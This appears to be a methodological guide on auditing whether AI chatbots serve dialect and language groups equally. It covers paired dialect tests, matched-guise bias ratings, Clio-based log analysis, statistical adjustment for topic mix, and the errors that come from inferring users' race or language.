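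How directly the user asked mattered even more when the model had to carry out tasks. In a test of 50 conversations, hinting at a request instead of stating it cut the success rate by 22.4 points, from 52.7% to 30.3%. The model mostly left out required steps and didn't take clearly more wrong ones. People differ in how directly they ask for things, partly because of what their culture considers polite. A dialect test in which every request is equally direct would miss this effect.

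### How much fluency costs

FABLE covers open-ended writing, such as emails and stories, which has no single correct answer. Zhou and colleagues gave the same 5,000 variants to each of their 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The gain mentioned earlier, 0.04 to 0.14 points for one step in one fluency feature, was therefore between a fifth and two-thirds of the gain from a tenfold increase in model size.

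Content and mechanics had the largest effects. The content result is hard to interpret because a vague request should get a vaguer answer. The mechanics result seems to conflict with Yang's finding that random typing errors lowered small models' accuracy by at most 1.2 points, while African American English lowered it by 3.1. This may be partly because Yang's problems had fixed answers, which a model can often reach despite typos, while Zhou and colleagues scored the whole text. The five features also tend to rise and fall together, so it is hard to attribute an effect to any one of them.

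The scoring method may exaggerate the gap. The judge saw a fluent translation of the request, not the version the model received. This kept the judge from marking answers down for the user's English, but if the less fluent version had lost a detail, the judge would penalise the model for ignoring something that wasn't in its prompt. People who checked 100 of the translations gave them an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, so some details probably were lost. Anyone running a similar test can avoid this by using only pairs of requests that have been checked to have the same meaning.

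### Three explanations for a worse answer

A model may give a dialect speaker a worse answer because it misunderstood the request, mirrored the writer's style, or judged the writer. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, instructing the model to write more fluently won't help if it misread the question.

**Misunderstanding** explains much of the accuracy loss in the email test. The assistant searched the user's mail, then answered from the five emails it found. With the best of three search methods, dialect lowered the share of searches that found the right email by 0.9 points but lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, so most of the loss came after the search. Chen and colleagues read the wrong answers and found that rewording a request more often led the model to misread it than to decline it.

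Some misunderstanding may come from the way models split text into tokens. African American English needs slightly more tokens per word than standard English, about 0.07 more in Yang's set of tweets. To test whether this matters, Yang had nine small models process the problems letter by letter. The accuracy gap grew in five of them and shrank in four, so the splitting is probably not the main cause.

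Yang then looked for gaps at other stages of training. A model learns by adjusting its internal numbers after each text, and Yang measured how similar these adjustments were for different texts. The two versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for unrelated problems in standard English. Yang takes this as a sign that models find dialect harder to learn from. The result does show that the adjustments depend heavily on wording, but deleting 15% of the letters had almost the same effect (0.36).

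Reward models, which score answers during later training, had no consistent preference. On average, they favoured standard English in programming problems and African American English in logic and planning. Yang trained no models, so these results show where differences appear but not which difference causes the lower accuracy.

**Mirroring** means that the model adapts its own writing to the user's. Kou and colleagues measured it with matched requests. They first removed from each reply any wording copied from the request, because repeating a user's phrase isn't the same as adopting a dialect. They then calculated the dialect density $D$, the share of places where a dialect feature could appear and did. The amount of mirroring is

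$$\frac{D_{\text{replies to dialect}} - D_{\text{replies to standard}}}{D_{\text{dialect requests}} - D_{\text{standard requests}}}$$

A result of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means they don't differ. Suppose dialect features appear in 60% of the places where they could occur in the dialect requests, and in none of those places in the standard requests. If they appear in 3% of the possible places in replies to the dialect requests and in none in replies to the standard ones, the result is 0.03 / 0.60 = 0.05.

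Across five public chatbots, the figure was at most 0.009 for African American English, but 0.09 to 0.21 for British spelling and 0.12 to 0.50 for Nigerian Pidgin. The chatbots therefore answer speakers of African American English almost entirely in standard English. This may not be a fault, since some speakers would find an imitation of their dialect insulting. Kou and colleagues think speakers should decide whether chatbots answer them in their dialect.

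A model can give similar replies to users of different dialects even when its training favoured some dialects over others. Kou and colleagues examined ten open models, adjusting for how likely each reply already was. In all ten, training on preferred answers favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish, the informal English of Singapore. This comparison requires access to the model before and after that stage of training, so most checkers will have to rely on the replies.

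Zhou and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they measured other features. Models didn't copy users' spelling and grammar mistakes, which fits the findings of Kou and colleagues. But when a request had poorer organisation or vocabulary, so did the answer. This mirroring does more harm, since a person who asks for help with an English email usually wants it to be better than their own writing. The evidence for mirroring is weaker than the evidence for the fall in quality. It comes from only three older models, and the analysis included organisation, which the researchers had dropped from their main analysis because it overlapped too much with the other features.

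**Judging the writer** is the hardest explanation to establish, because a model can react to who is writing without mentioning it.

### Matched-guise tests

Sociolinguists have used the matched-guise method since at least 1960 to study how people judge speakers by their language or dialect. Listeners hear recordings of the same person speaking in two languages or dialects, believe they are hearing two people, and rate each one's character. Since the speaker is the same, a difference in the ratings reflects attitudes to the language or dialect.

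In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues adapted the method to language models by having them describe a person who writes a given tweet. According to Kondapally and colleagues, the models gave more negative descriptions for African American English than for standard English with the same meaning. Kondapally's team then asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, all now old, to rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

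When the models rated each tweet alone, they gave the standard versions higher scores on positive traits and lower scores on negative ones. The gaps were mostly small or moderate. The gap for being articulate was among the largest, at about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, while the gap for determination was under 0.2.

When the models rated both versions together, the gaps generally grew, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. Two tweets with the same meaning differ mainly in dialect, so a model rating them together may exaggerate that difference. Other versions of Llama didn't consistently show this increase.

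Naming the dialects widened the gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini in the side-by-side test. When the models rated tweets one at a time, naming the dialect reduced the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama.

These ratings are evidence that models associate dialect with bad traits, but they don't show that users get worse answers. The models also rated the content of the tweets, not their writers. A low score for being articulate may partly describe the text, but a low score for intelligence is harder to justify.

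The results also matter for choosing a judge. If one of two answers contains some dialect, a judge comparing them side by side may mark that answer down just for the dialect. Scoring the answers one at a time or counting facts reduces this risk.

### Dialect compared with a stated identity

Haq and Saldías tried to separate the effect of a user's dialect from the effect of their stated identity. Besides the profiles described earlier, which stated a race or nationality, they tested versions with no stated identity and an instruction written in standard English, African American English or Singlish. In total, they collected over 24,000 responses to 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia.

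Only one of the two models, Gemma 3 12B, ever refused. Its refusal rate was 7.5 percentage points higher when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be White. Refusals became rare with dialect instructions. Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect acts as a "jailbreak", a way around safety training.

Their own counts don't support this for African American English. Nearly 98% of the refusals were what they call soft ones, such as asking for the full prompt. Each version had about 2,200 responses, which gives these approximate rates:

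| What the model saw | Soft refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English, user states that he is Black | 630 | 29% |
| African American English, no stated identity | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 | 4% |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 16 | 1% |

Dialect should be compared with standard English when neither version states an identity. In that comparison, African American English had no fewer refusals, so most of the drop from 29% to 5% comes from removing the identity statement. Singlish did have fewer refusals, but this result comes from a single wording of the instruction. Both dialect instructions also mention that the user needs help, which the standard one doesn't.

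Asking for the full prompt looks more like confusion over an unfinished sentence than caution, so misunderstanding may explain many of these refusals. It can't be the whole explanation, because the refusal rate changed with the stated race even when the sentence stayed the same.

These results are compatible with the lower accuracy Yang found in dialect. Haq and Saldías put only the instruction in dialect. The sentence the model had to complete was in standard English, so the model had little to misread. They also counted refusals, which don't measure accuracy.

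### Telling the explanations apart

None of these studies separates all three explanations, but a fairly small experiment could. The checker first sends an unrelated message in dialect, such as a remark about the weather, and then sends the request in standard English in the same conversation. The model still has evidence of who is writing, but it has no dialect to interpret in the request.

Another version keeps the request in dialect but asks for an answer in polished standard English. The table shows the result each explanation predicts, compared with a standard request.

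| What the checker sends | Misunderstanding | Mirroring | Judging the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in dialect | Worse answer | Worse style, same facts | Facts left out, or a refusal |
| Standard request after a message in dialect | No loss | Worse style, same facts | Facts left out, or a refusal |
| Request in dialect, with the instruction | Still worse | Loss mostly gone | Still worse |

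The checker has to score facts and refusals separately from style, because a single quality score would mix mirroring of the user's style with differences in facts and refusals. Each version also needs a standard English control with the same added message or instruction, since the addition alone may change the answers.

Suppose a model gives complete answers to 90% of requests written in the standard language and 82% of requests written in dialect. When a standard request follows a dialect remark about the weather, the figure is 88%, compared with 90% when the remark is also in the standard language. About 2 of the 8 points would then come from the model's reaction to the writer, and the other 6 probably from misreading the request. The 2 points may be an underestimate, since one remark is a weaker signal than a whole request in dialect.

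The checker can test for misunderstanding more directly by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to restate each dialect request in standard English. Speakers of the dialect then mark which restatements are correct. If the gap remains among the requests the model restated correctly, misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause.

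## Comparing real conversations across groups

A provider's logs show how the model responds to people's own questions in their own words, which paired tests leave out. But users send a large chatbot millions of messages a day, far more than staff could read, and many contain things people wouldn't want a stranger to see. Providers can instead have a language model read the conversations and give staff only counts and general descriptions.

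### How Clio sorts conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool that Anthropic built for this, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. It works in four steps:

1. Extract features. Ordinary code records simple facts about each conversation, such as the number of messages. Claude answers questions about the rest, for example by summing up what the user wanted in a sentence that leaves out private details.
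2. Cluster. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then groups the summaries that lie close together, often into thousands of clusters.
3. Describe. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
4. Arrange in a hierarchy. Claude sorts the clusters under broader headings, and those under broader ones still.

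One WildChat user, for instance, asked for a caption for a video about why small shops should advertise with videos. Clio put the request in a cluster about social media captions, which it grouped under social media content and, more broadly, digital marketing.

Staff can colour the finished map by any feature, such as the share of conversations in Spanish or the share of refusals. Clio drops very small clusters and takes other steps to protect privacy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so a provider could afford to repeat a comparison whenever the model or the system prompt changes.

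### How accurate the sorting is

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 chats on 20 known topics, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. On a second set of chats about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%, partly because some categories overlapped and partly because Claude was reluctant to write such chats well.

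The small differences between languages are encouraging, but the 15 languages didn't include Yoruba or Swahili. Chats written by Claude are also probably tidier than real ones, in which people mix languages and change the subject. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster.

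Reviewers also checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations and found 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. If one user group has longer conversations than another, its requests could look more harmful than they are.

All these figures are about topics. Comparing groups also requires judging what the model did, and Anthropic warns that the original tests didn't cover such judgements. When asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a fault even where there is none, so the question needs a "nothing notable" option. Cluster sizes are also partly random, and two runs on the same data produce different clusters. A checker who wants to count refusals should therefore have the model choose from fixed labels, such as "refused", "answered" and "deflected", and validate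 those labels in each language, as with any other judge.

The results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Anthropic (2026) let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, run their own studies through the tool. It withheld all results from one Oxford question because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters. These mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The teams first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read everything, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

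### Finding over-flagging and under-flagging by language

Anthropic also runs separate safety classifiers that flag harmful conversations. To check them, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. They compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across clusters.

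Where the classifiers' flags and the concern ratings disagreed, one of the two was probably wrong. The classifiers over-flagged some material of low concern, often flagging the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and job applications, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details. They also under-flagged some material of high concern. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

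The same comparison could reveal differences between user groups if a provider split each cluster by language. Here is an invented example:

| Cluster | Language | Flagged | Average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job applications | English | 2% | 1.2 |
| Job applications | Portuguese | 9% | 1.2 |
| Explicit role-play | English | 60% | 3.9 |
| Explicit role-play | Thai | 25% | 3.9 |

The filter seems to flag too many Portuguese job applications and too few Thai role-plays. But the concern rating also comes from a model, Claude. Its ratings of the same 200 conversations correlated 0.84 with people's, though Tamkin and colleagues don't break this figure down by language. If Claude and the filter both miss harm in Thai, the concern rating and the flag rate will both be low even for a harmful cluster. Thai speakers therefore have to read some conversations that neither flagged, which may mean recruiting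 volunteers who agree to share theirs.

### Why raw gaps mislead

Suppose a model refuses 1% of coding questions and 10% of medical questions, whoever asks. In group A, half the questions are medical and half are about coding, so its refusal rate is 5.5%. In group B, 10% are medical and the rest are about coding, so its rate is 1.9%. The raw gap is 3.6 percentage points even though the model treats both groups alike.

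A raw gap can be split into a part that comes from what people ask and a part that comes from how the model responds. If $p_{A,s}$ is the share of group A's conversations on topic $s$ and $\bar{Y}_{A,s}$ is its refusal rate there, then

$$\text{raw gap} = \sum_s (p_{A,s}-p_{B,s})\,\frac{\bar{Y}_{A,s}+\bar{Y}_{B,s}}{2} \;+\; \sum_s \frac{p_{A,s}+p_{B,s}}{2}\,(\bar{Y}_{A,s}-\bar{Y}_{B,s})$$

The first sum is the effect of the topics, and the second is an adjusted gap. In the example, they are 3.6 and 0 points. If the model instead refused 12% of group A's medical questions, the raw gap would be 4.6 points, of which 4.0 would come from the topics and 0.6 from the model's behaviour.

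User groups ask about different things. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) sorts the donated conversations from four countries by topic. Translation between Urdu and English stood out in Pakistan, current affairs in Nigeria, and health in India and Brazil. Many of these uses can't be distinguished in the 24 standard categories that OpenAI uses for its own reports. For example, questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice both count as practical guidance. Adjusting for categories this broad would leave much of the difference in topics uncorrected, and the remainder would look like a difference in the model's behaviour.

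Two studies suggest that the content of a conversation often affects a model's answers more than who the user is. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 agreed with beliefs expressed by women 19 percentage points more often than with those expressed by men, but only effects of conversation content remained statistically significant after a stricter correction for multiple comparisons. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) placed real chat histories before the same high-stakes questions and found that the answers differed mainly with the topics of the histories. For example, models were more likely to recommend seeing a doctor after chats about animals and pets. The models were also poor at working out who the users were.

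A difference between groups still affects people when it comes from the topics they discuss. If one group talks about pets more than another, the model will more often tell people in that group to see a doctor. The remedy is then to correct how the model uses its memory of earlier chats, because its reaction to the group isn't the cause.

### Matching, weighting and regression

There are three common ways to compare like with like. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses versions of all three to study what users do after a refusal, comparing conversations that a model refused with similar ones that it answered. The same methods work for comparing user groups.

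With matching, the checker pairs each request from group A with a nearly identical one from group B and compares the answers. Kireyev matched opening messages by their embeddings and by a score for how risky each message was. For a comparison across languages, the embedding model has to give a Hindi request and its Russian translation similar embeddings. It's worth testing the model on known translations first, because a poor one would match requests that have little in common.

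Weighting keeps all the conversations but counts some more than others. In the example above, each medical question from group B would count five times and each coding question 0.56 times. Half of group B's weighted total would then be medical, as in group A, and group B's refusal rate would be 5.5%, the same as group A's. With many features, software estimates the propensity score $e$, which is the probability that a conversation with those features comes from group A, and gives each conversation from group B the weight $e/(1-e)$.

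Regression fits an equation to all the conversations at once:

$$Y = a + b\,G + c\,M$$

Here $G$ is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and $M$ is 1 for medical questions and 0 for coding. The adjusted gap is $b$. In the original example, the fit gives $a$ = 1%, $c$ = 9 points and $b$ = 0. This simple equation assumes that the gap is the same for every topic. It also gives an estimate of the gap for topics that only one group asks about, even though there is nothing to compare.

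Kireyev's main estimates combine regression with weighting, so in large samples they are accurate as long as one of the two models is right. But no method can make up for a lack of comparable conversations. Kireyev excluded Llama 2 13B from the main results because it refused 68% of the risky requests, which left too few answers to compare. The same problem arises when only one user group asks about, say, a particular country's residence permits.

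The adjusted gap also depends on which group's mix of topics is used to weight it. If the model refuses 12% of group A's medical questions and 10% of group B's, the adjusted gap is 1.0 point with group A's mix and 0.2 points with group B's. A checker should also publish the gap for each topic, since a patient asking medical questions would experience the 2-point gap.

Features that nobody recorded are a harder problem. Kireyev's comparison has an advantage here because a model's answers are partly random, so among users who send nearly identical requests, which one gets a refusal is close to random. But people's languages aren't randomly assigned, so those who write to a chatbot in Hindi may differ from those who write in Russian in age, work and reasons for asking, even when their questions match.

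A checker can calculate how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain the gap. For matched pairs, Kireyev reports this strength as a number called Γ (gamma). In a comparison of user groups, a Γ of 3 would mean that, to explain the result, some unrecorded feature would have to triple the odds that one conversation in a pair came from group A. Kireyev counts a Γ of 3 or more as strong. A gap with a Γ of 1.1 could easily come from a small difference in how people phrase their questions.

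### When adjusting hides a real gap

Adjusting for every feature in the log can hide a real difference between groups, because some of those features are results of what the model did. Suppose each group asks 1,000 harmless questions about medication, and the model refuses 100 from group A and 50 from group B. A second model then reads each whole conversation and assigns it a topic. It files every refused conversation under "unsafe medical requests" and every answered one under "medication". The refusal rate is then 100% for both groups in the first topic and 0% for both in the second, so the gap after adjusting for topic is zero, although the model refused group A twice as often as group B.

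The model's behaviour also affects how long conversations last. In about half of the cases that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. Suppose a model refuses 20% of group A's first messages and 10% of group B's, and that users in both groups send a second message 40% of the time after an answer and 23% of the time after a refusal. Comparing conversations of the same length shrinks the 10-point gap in refusal rates only to 9.8 points. Researchers often drop short conversations because they seem to contain so little, but leaving out everyone who sent just one message shrinks the gap to 6.6 points.

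Refusals can easily drop out of a sample. For example, *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) studied 100,000 English conversations from WildChat after removing those in which the chatbot refused immediately. That was reasonable for a study of failures that nobody notices, but it left few refusals for anyone who wants to reuse the sample to compare them.

The best protection is to adjust only for features fixed before the model's first reply, for example by labelling the topic from the user's opening message alone. Even this is not fully reliable for people who have used the chatbot before. Anthropic's figures from February 2026, reported by PPC Land, show that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded in their conversations more often than newer users, even after adjusting for task, model and country. Adjusting for experience too could mislead, because if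 Claude serves a group badly, its members may give up within weeks, and their lack of experience is then partly a result of the bad service.

### Claude's values in 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) is the largest published comparison of this kind. It measures which values Claude expresses, such as encouragement or accuracy, when someone asks for advice or an opinion. It mostly covers tone, and to some extent honesty, among the five behaviours to measure.

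The list of values came from an earlier study. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used a model to identify 3,307 values in Claude's replies, drawing on 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week. The values Claude expressed depended heavily on the task. For instance, "healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in relationship advice. Claude also tended to express values that the user had just expressed. Any comparison between languages therefore has to account for both the task and the values users express.

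For the 2026 study, the researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339 by hand. They sampled 309,815 conversations, split evenly across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 for each pair of model and language. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the conversations came from two weeks in May. Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation, and recorded the task, the topic and the user's own values.

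A statistical technique then combined values that tend to appear together into four axes. Each value has a weight on each axis, and a conversation's position is roughly the sum of the weights of the values in it. On the axis from warmth to rigor, encouragement moves a conversation toward warmth and accuracy moves it toward rigor. The comparison between languages uses positions adjusted for task, topic and the user's values.

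| Axis | Languages towards the first end | Languages towards the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference – caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth – rigor | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth – brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candor – execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude's behaviour differed most across languages on warmth versus rigor and on candor (being open about doubts and errors) versus execution (giving a polished, confident result). In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and praised people's ideas more. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence.

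Anthropic gives figures in the text only for the models and plots the languages in a chart. Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and 0.23 towards depth. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 towards deference, 0.17 towards warmth and 0.14 towards brevity, while Opus 4.6 leaned no more than 0.10 in any direction. Anthropic calls these differences small compared with the variation between conversations. If positions follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time. The figure would be 50% if the models were the same, so few users would notice the difference in a single chat.

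### Testing the study's claims

Anthropic reports that the four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values. The Decoder specifies that this is 15% of the variation left after the adjustments. By comparison, four axes would capture only about 1.2% if all 339 values varied equally and independently. But the axes were selected for how well they describe differences between conversations in general, so a value that is rare overall but much more common in one language could have almost no influence on them. Two languages with the same position on all four axes might still differ in ways that matter, so a checker with access to the labels should also compare the 339 values individually.

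The Decoder reports that more warmth tended to come with less rigor, and more deference with less caution, but that candor and execution, the two ends of another axis, could appear in the same conversation. So Claude's lean towards execution in Indonesian doesn't establish that it is less honest in Indonesian. Counting only the candor values would be a better measure of honesty.

A bigger worry is that Claude labelled its own conversations. Sonnet 4.6, which assigned the labels, was one of the three models under study. For comparing languages, the main danger is that Sonnet might label Hindi conversations differently from English ones, for instance by counting ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth. According to The Decoder, Anthropic tested for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages but couldn't fully rule out bias. A translated conversation keeps the manners of the original,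 so this test can show whether Sonnet reacts to the language itself, but it is less able to show whether Sonnet misreads the way people and models naturally write in Hindi. Native speakers would have to rate conversations originally written in Hindi to settle that.

Reviewers of the 2025 study agreed with 98.8% of the labels, but such a check is better at catching wrongly listed values than missed ones. If Sonnet misses more values in some languages, those languages could shift along the axes.

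Adjusting for the user's values could make the gaps look too small or too large. They would look too small if Claude's warmth leads users to express warmer values, because the adjustment would then remove part of the effect it was meant to isolate. The Oxford team in Anthropic's pilot found that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, though this doesn't show which came first. The gaps would look too large if people write more warmly in Hindi without stating any values, because adjusting for stated values can't remove a difference in tone. Anthropic lists mirroring the user's tone among Sonnet 4.6's distinctive behaviours, and in the 2025 study 54.9% of conversations contained no stated user values.

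The study also includes only subjective tasks, so it provides little evidence about wrong facts or refusals of ordinary questions. In 2025 the same kind of filter kept 44% of conversations. It selected them by whether Claude's *replies* relied mainly on facts or on interpretation, so the model's behaviour partly determined which conversations were included. If the 2026 filter worked the same way, and Claude answered a question with facts in Russian but with reassurance in Hindi, only the Hindi conversation would be included.

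Claude's tone probably differs between languages on similar tasks, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the difference is a reaction to the language itself. Anthropic suggests that a business plan could seem better or worse depending on whether Claude gives its feedback in Hindi or in Russian, but the study didn't test this prediction. Researchers could check it with a simple paired test, sending Claude 200 plans with known flaws in both languages and counting the flaws it points out in each. The result would also help show whether Claude's extra warmth in Hindi leads it to leave out useful criticism, which matters in deciding whether the difference is a fault.

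### Other logs and public collections

Other published log studies mostly describe what people use chatbots for. OpenAI's reports on ChatGPT, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe them, give totals by topic and infer demographics from names, and outsiders can't reanalyse the data. The studies in Anthropic's pilot used about 250,000 conversations each, but they were about collaboration, users' feelings and productivity. The pilot shows that an outside team can use a provider's logs to study its own questions, and a future team could compare refusals across languages.

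Outsiders can use public collections, but these can become too small once they are divided by group and topic. *ShareChat* (2025) has 142,808 conversations in 95 languages from five platforms. English makes up 61.8% of them and Japanese 18.0%, and no other language reaches 3%, or about 4,300 conversations. Refusals are also rare. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that they made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of about a million conversations, and fewer than 1% in WildChat. If 1% of ShareChat's conversations included a refusal, there would be at most about 43 such conversations in its third most common language, too few to divide by topic.

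The mix of requests is unusual too. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on two of these collections and found that a large number of requests in WildChat were for image-generator prompts, while many people in LMSYS-Chat-1M were testing what the models would refuse. Adjusting for topic helps, but it can't make up for ordinary questions that are missing from the data.

One busy user can also distort the results. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined 450 WildChat conversations and found refusals in 36.0% of those with GPT-3.5 and 27.2% of those with GPT-4. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant once the researchers treated conversations from the same internet address as related. WildChat records these addresses in scrambled form, but the same correction is impossible in LMSYS-Chat-1M because it has no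 user identifiers.

Groups can be compared without examining the model's answers by looking for signs that users are unhappy, such as repeating a request, but automatic methods may miss more of these signs in some languages. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) tested automatic ways of spotting dissatisfaction in ChatGPT conversations. The method that worked best in English compared each message with the user's previous one, and it lost its advantage in other languages. Using it for every language could find fewer unhappy users in Polish just because the method is worse at recognising them.

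## Finding out which group a user belongs to

To compare real conversations across groups, a provider has to know who belongs to which group. It can usually see what language somebody wrote in, but rarely their race, their schooling or whether English is their first language. It can find out in four ways, each of which misses some people or puts them in the wrong group.

| Method | What it costs | Whom it misses or misplaces |
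|---|---|---|
| Detect the language of the messages | Almost nothing | People who mix languages, write very little or use the chatbot in a second language |
| Ask users | A survey, and possibly some users' trust | People who don't answer |
| Recruit people who state their attributes | Payment and weeks of work for a few dozen people per group | People who don't sign up for paid studies |
| Estimate the attribute from a proxy | Little money, but errors that can hide or inflate a gap | People whose name, address or writing is untypical of their group |

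### Detecting the language

Language detection software compares the letters and words of a text with samples of each language. It works well on a long paragraph of Spanish, but is much less reliable for short messages like "ok thanks", Hindi written in Roman letters, and closely related languages such as Indonesian and Malay.

Even a tiny error rate can fill a rare language's group with conversations in other languages. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are in Yoruba, and the software recognises 95% of them but also labels 0.1% of all the others as Yoruba. The Yoruba group will then contain 950 real Yoruba conversations and 999 in other languages, so any refusal rate for the group will be based mostly on conversations that aren't in Yoruba. A Yoruba speaker would discover this in an afternoon by reading 200 of the messages labelled Yoruba. Dropping short messages also helps, but this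 leaves out people who write briefly.

Many people switch languages within a chat. It is better to put these mixed chats in their own group than to assign them to one language, because their users may get different service from people who use only one of the languages. As with topics, the label should come from the user's opening message. If a model answers a Yoruba request with a long refusal in English, software that reads both sides may label the chat as English, and the Yoruba figures will omit the refusal.

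The language a user writes in is also a poor guide to their background. A Yoruba speaker who writes in English counts as an English user, which is fine for testing the model's Yoruba but not for finding out how well it serves Nigerians.

### Asking users

You can ask people their race or first language, but many won't say. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) note in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that US health plans lack race data for most of their members, partly because it is expensive to collect and partly because people fear discrimination. In some fields, the law also forbids asking.

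Survey nonresponse distorts the comparison most when it depends on how the model has treated the user. Suppose group A has 1,000 users, and the model refuses 16% of the requests from half of them and 4% of the requests from the other half, for an average of 10%. If 10% of the often-refused users answer the survey and 30% of the others do, the average refusal rate among those who answer is only 7%. If group B's refusal rate is 4% and its members' likelihood of answering doesn't depend on how the model treats them, the survey would show a gap of 3 percentage points instead of the actual 6.

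Providers can partly check whether survey respondents are representative, because they also have logs for users who didn't respond. If the model refuses respondents' requests less often than those of users in general, the survey has probably missed the people with the worst experience. Matching refusal rates are reassuring but not conclusive, because opposite errors in two groups could cancel out.

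### Estimating race from a surname and an address

When asking isn't possible, US researchers and regulators often estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It supported the government's case against Ally Bank over car loans, which ended in a $98 million settlement. The method combines two census figures: how people with a given surname divide by race, and what share of each race lives in a given area. Multiplying the two gives each race a score, and the estimated chance that someone belongs to a race is its share of the total score:

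$$\text{chance of race } i = \frac{n_i\,a_i}{n_1 a_1 + n_2 a_2 + \cdots}$$

Here $n_i$ is the share of people with the surname who belong to race $i$, and $a_i$ is the share of that race living in the area.

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are White. A certain neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 4 in 10,000 of its White residents. We multiply 0.6 by 1 and 0.4 by 4, which gives 0.6 and 1.6. Somebody with this surname in this neighbourhood therefore has a 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.6), or 27%, chance of being Black.

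The formula assumes that among people of the same race, a surname is unrelated to where they live. That is often false, since relatives share surnames and tend to live near each other. The method also needs an address, which a chatbot company may not have for users who don't pay.

*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) points out that the census often undercounts minorities, and that its surname list leaves out many minority surnames because it includes only names shared by at least 100 people.

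Researchers can check the estimate against North Carolina's voter records, which contain each voter's name and stated race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) did this for 1.85 million voters in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, with a version of the estimate that also uses first names. Of the voters it assigned to the Black group, 73.9% had said they were Black, and the equivalent figure for the White group was 86.1%. But it assigned only 65% of all Black voters to the Black group and 32% to the White group. For people outside the four largest groups, only 20% of its assignments were correct.

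### How mistakes shrink a gap

In the simplest case, we can calculate exactly how these mistakes change a measured gap. Suppose there are two groups, with true refusal rates $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. Let PPV be the share of users assigned to group A who really belong to it, and NPV the same share for group B. Suppose also that, within each true group, the model refuses misassigned users as often as correctly assigned ones.

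The users assigned to group A are then a mixture of the two true groups, and so are those assigned to group B:

$$\text{rate in assigned A} = \text{PPV}\,\mu_A + (1-\text{PPV})\,\mu_B$$

$$\text{rate in assigned B} = (1-\text{NPV})\,\mu_A + \text{NPV}\,\mu_B$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$\text{measured gap} = (\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1)\,(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

With a PPV of 0.7, an NPV of 0.9 and true refusal rates of 8% and 4%, the measured rates are 6.8% and 4.4%, so a true gap of 4 points is measured as 2.4. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) derives a limit on this error, which is the true gap times the sum of the two shares of wrong assignments. In this example the limit is 4 × (0.3 + 0.1), or 1.6 points, which equals the actual error.

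A checker who knows both shares can reverse the shrinkage by dividing 2.4 by 0.6, which gives 4. The division also magnifies the noise, so a margin of error of 1 point becomes 1.7 points.

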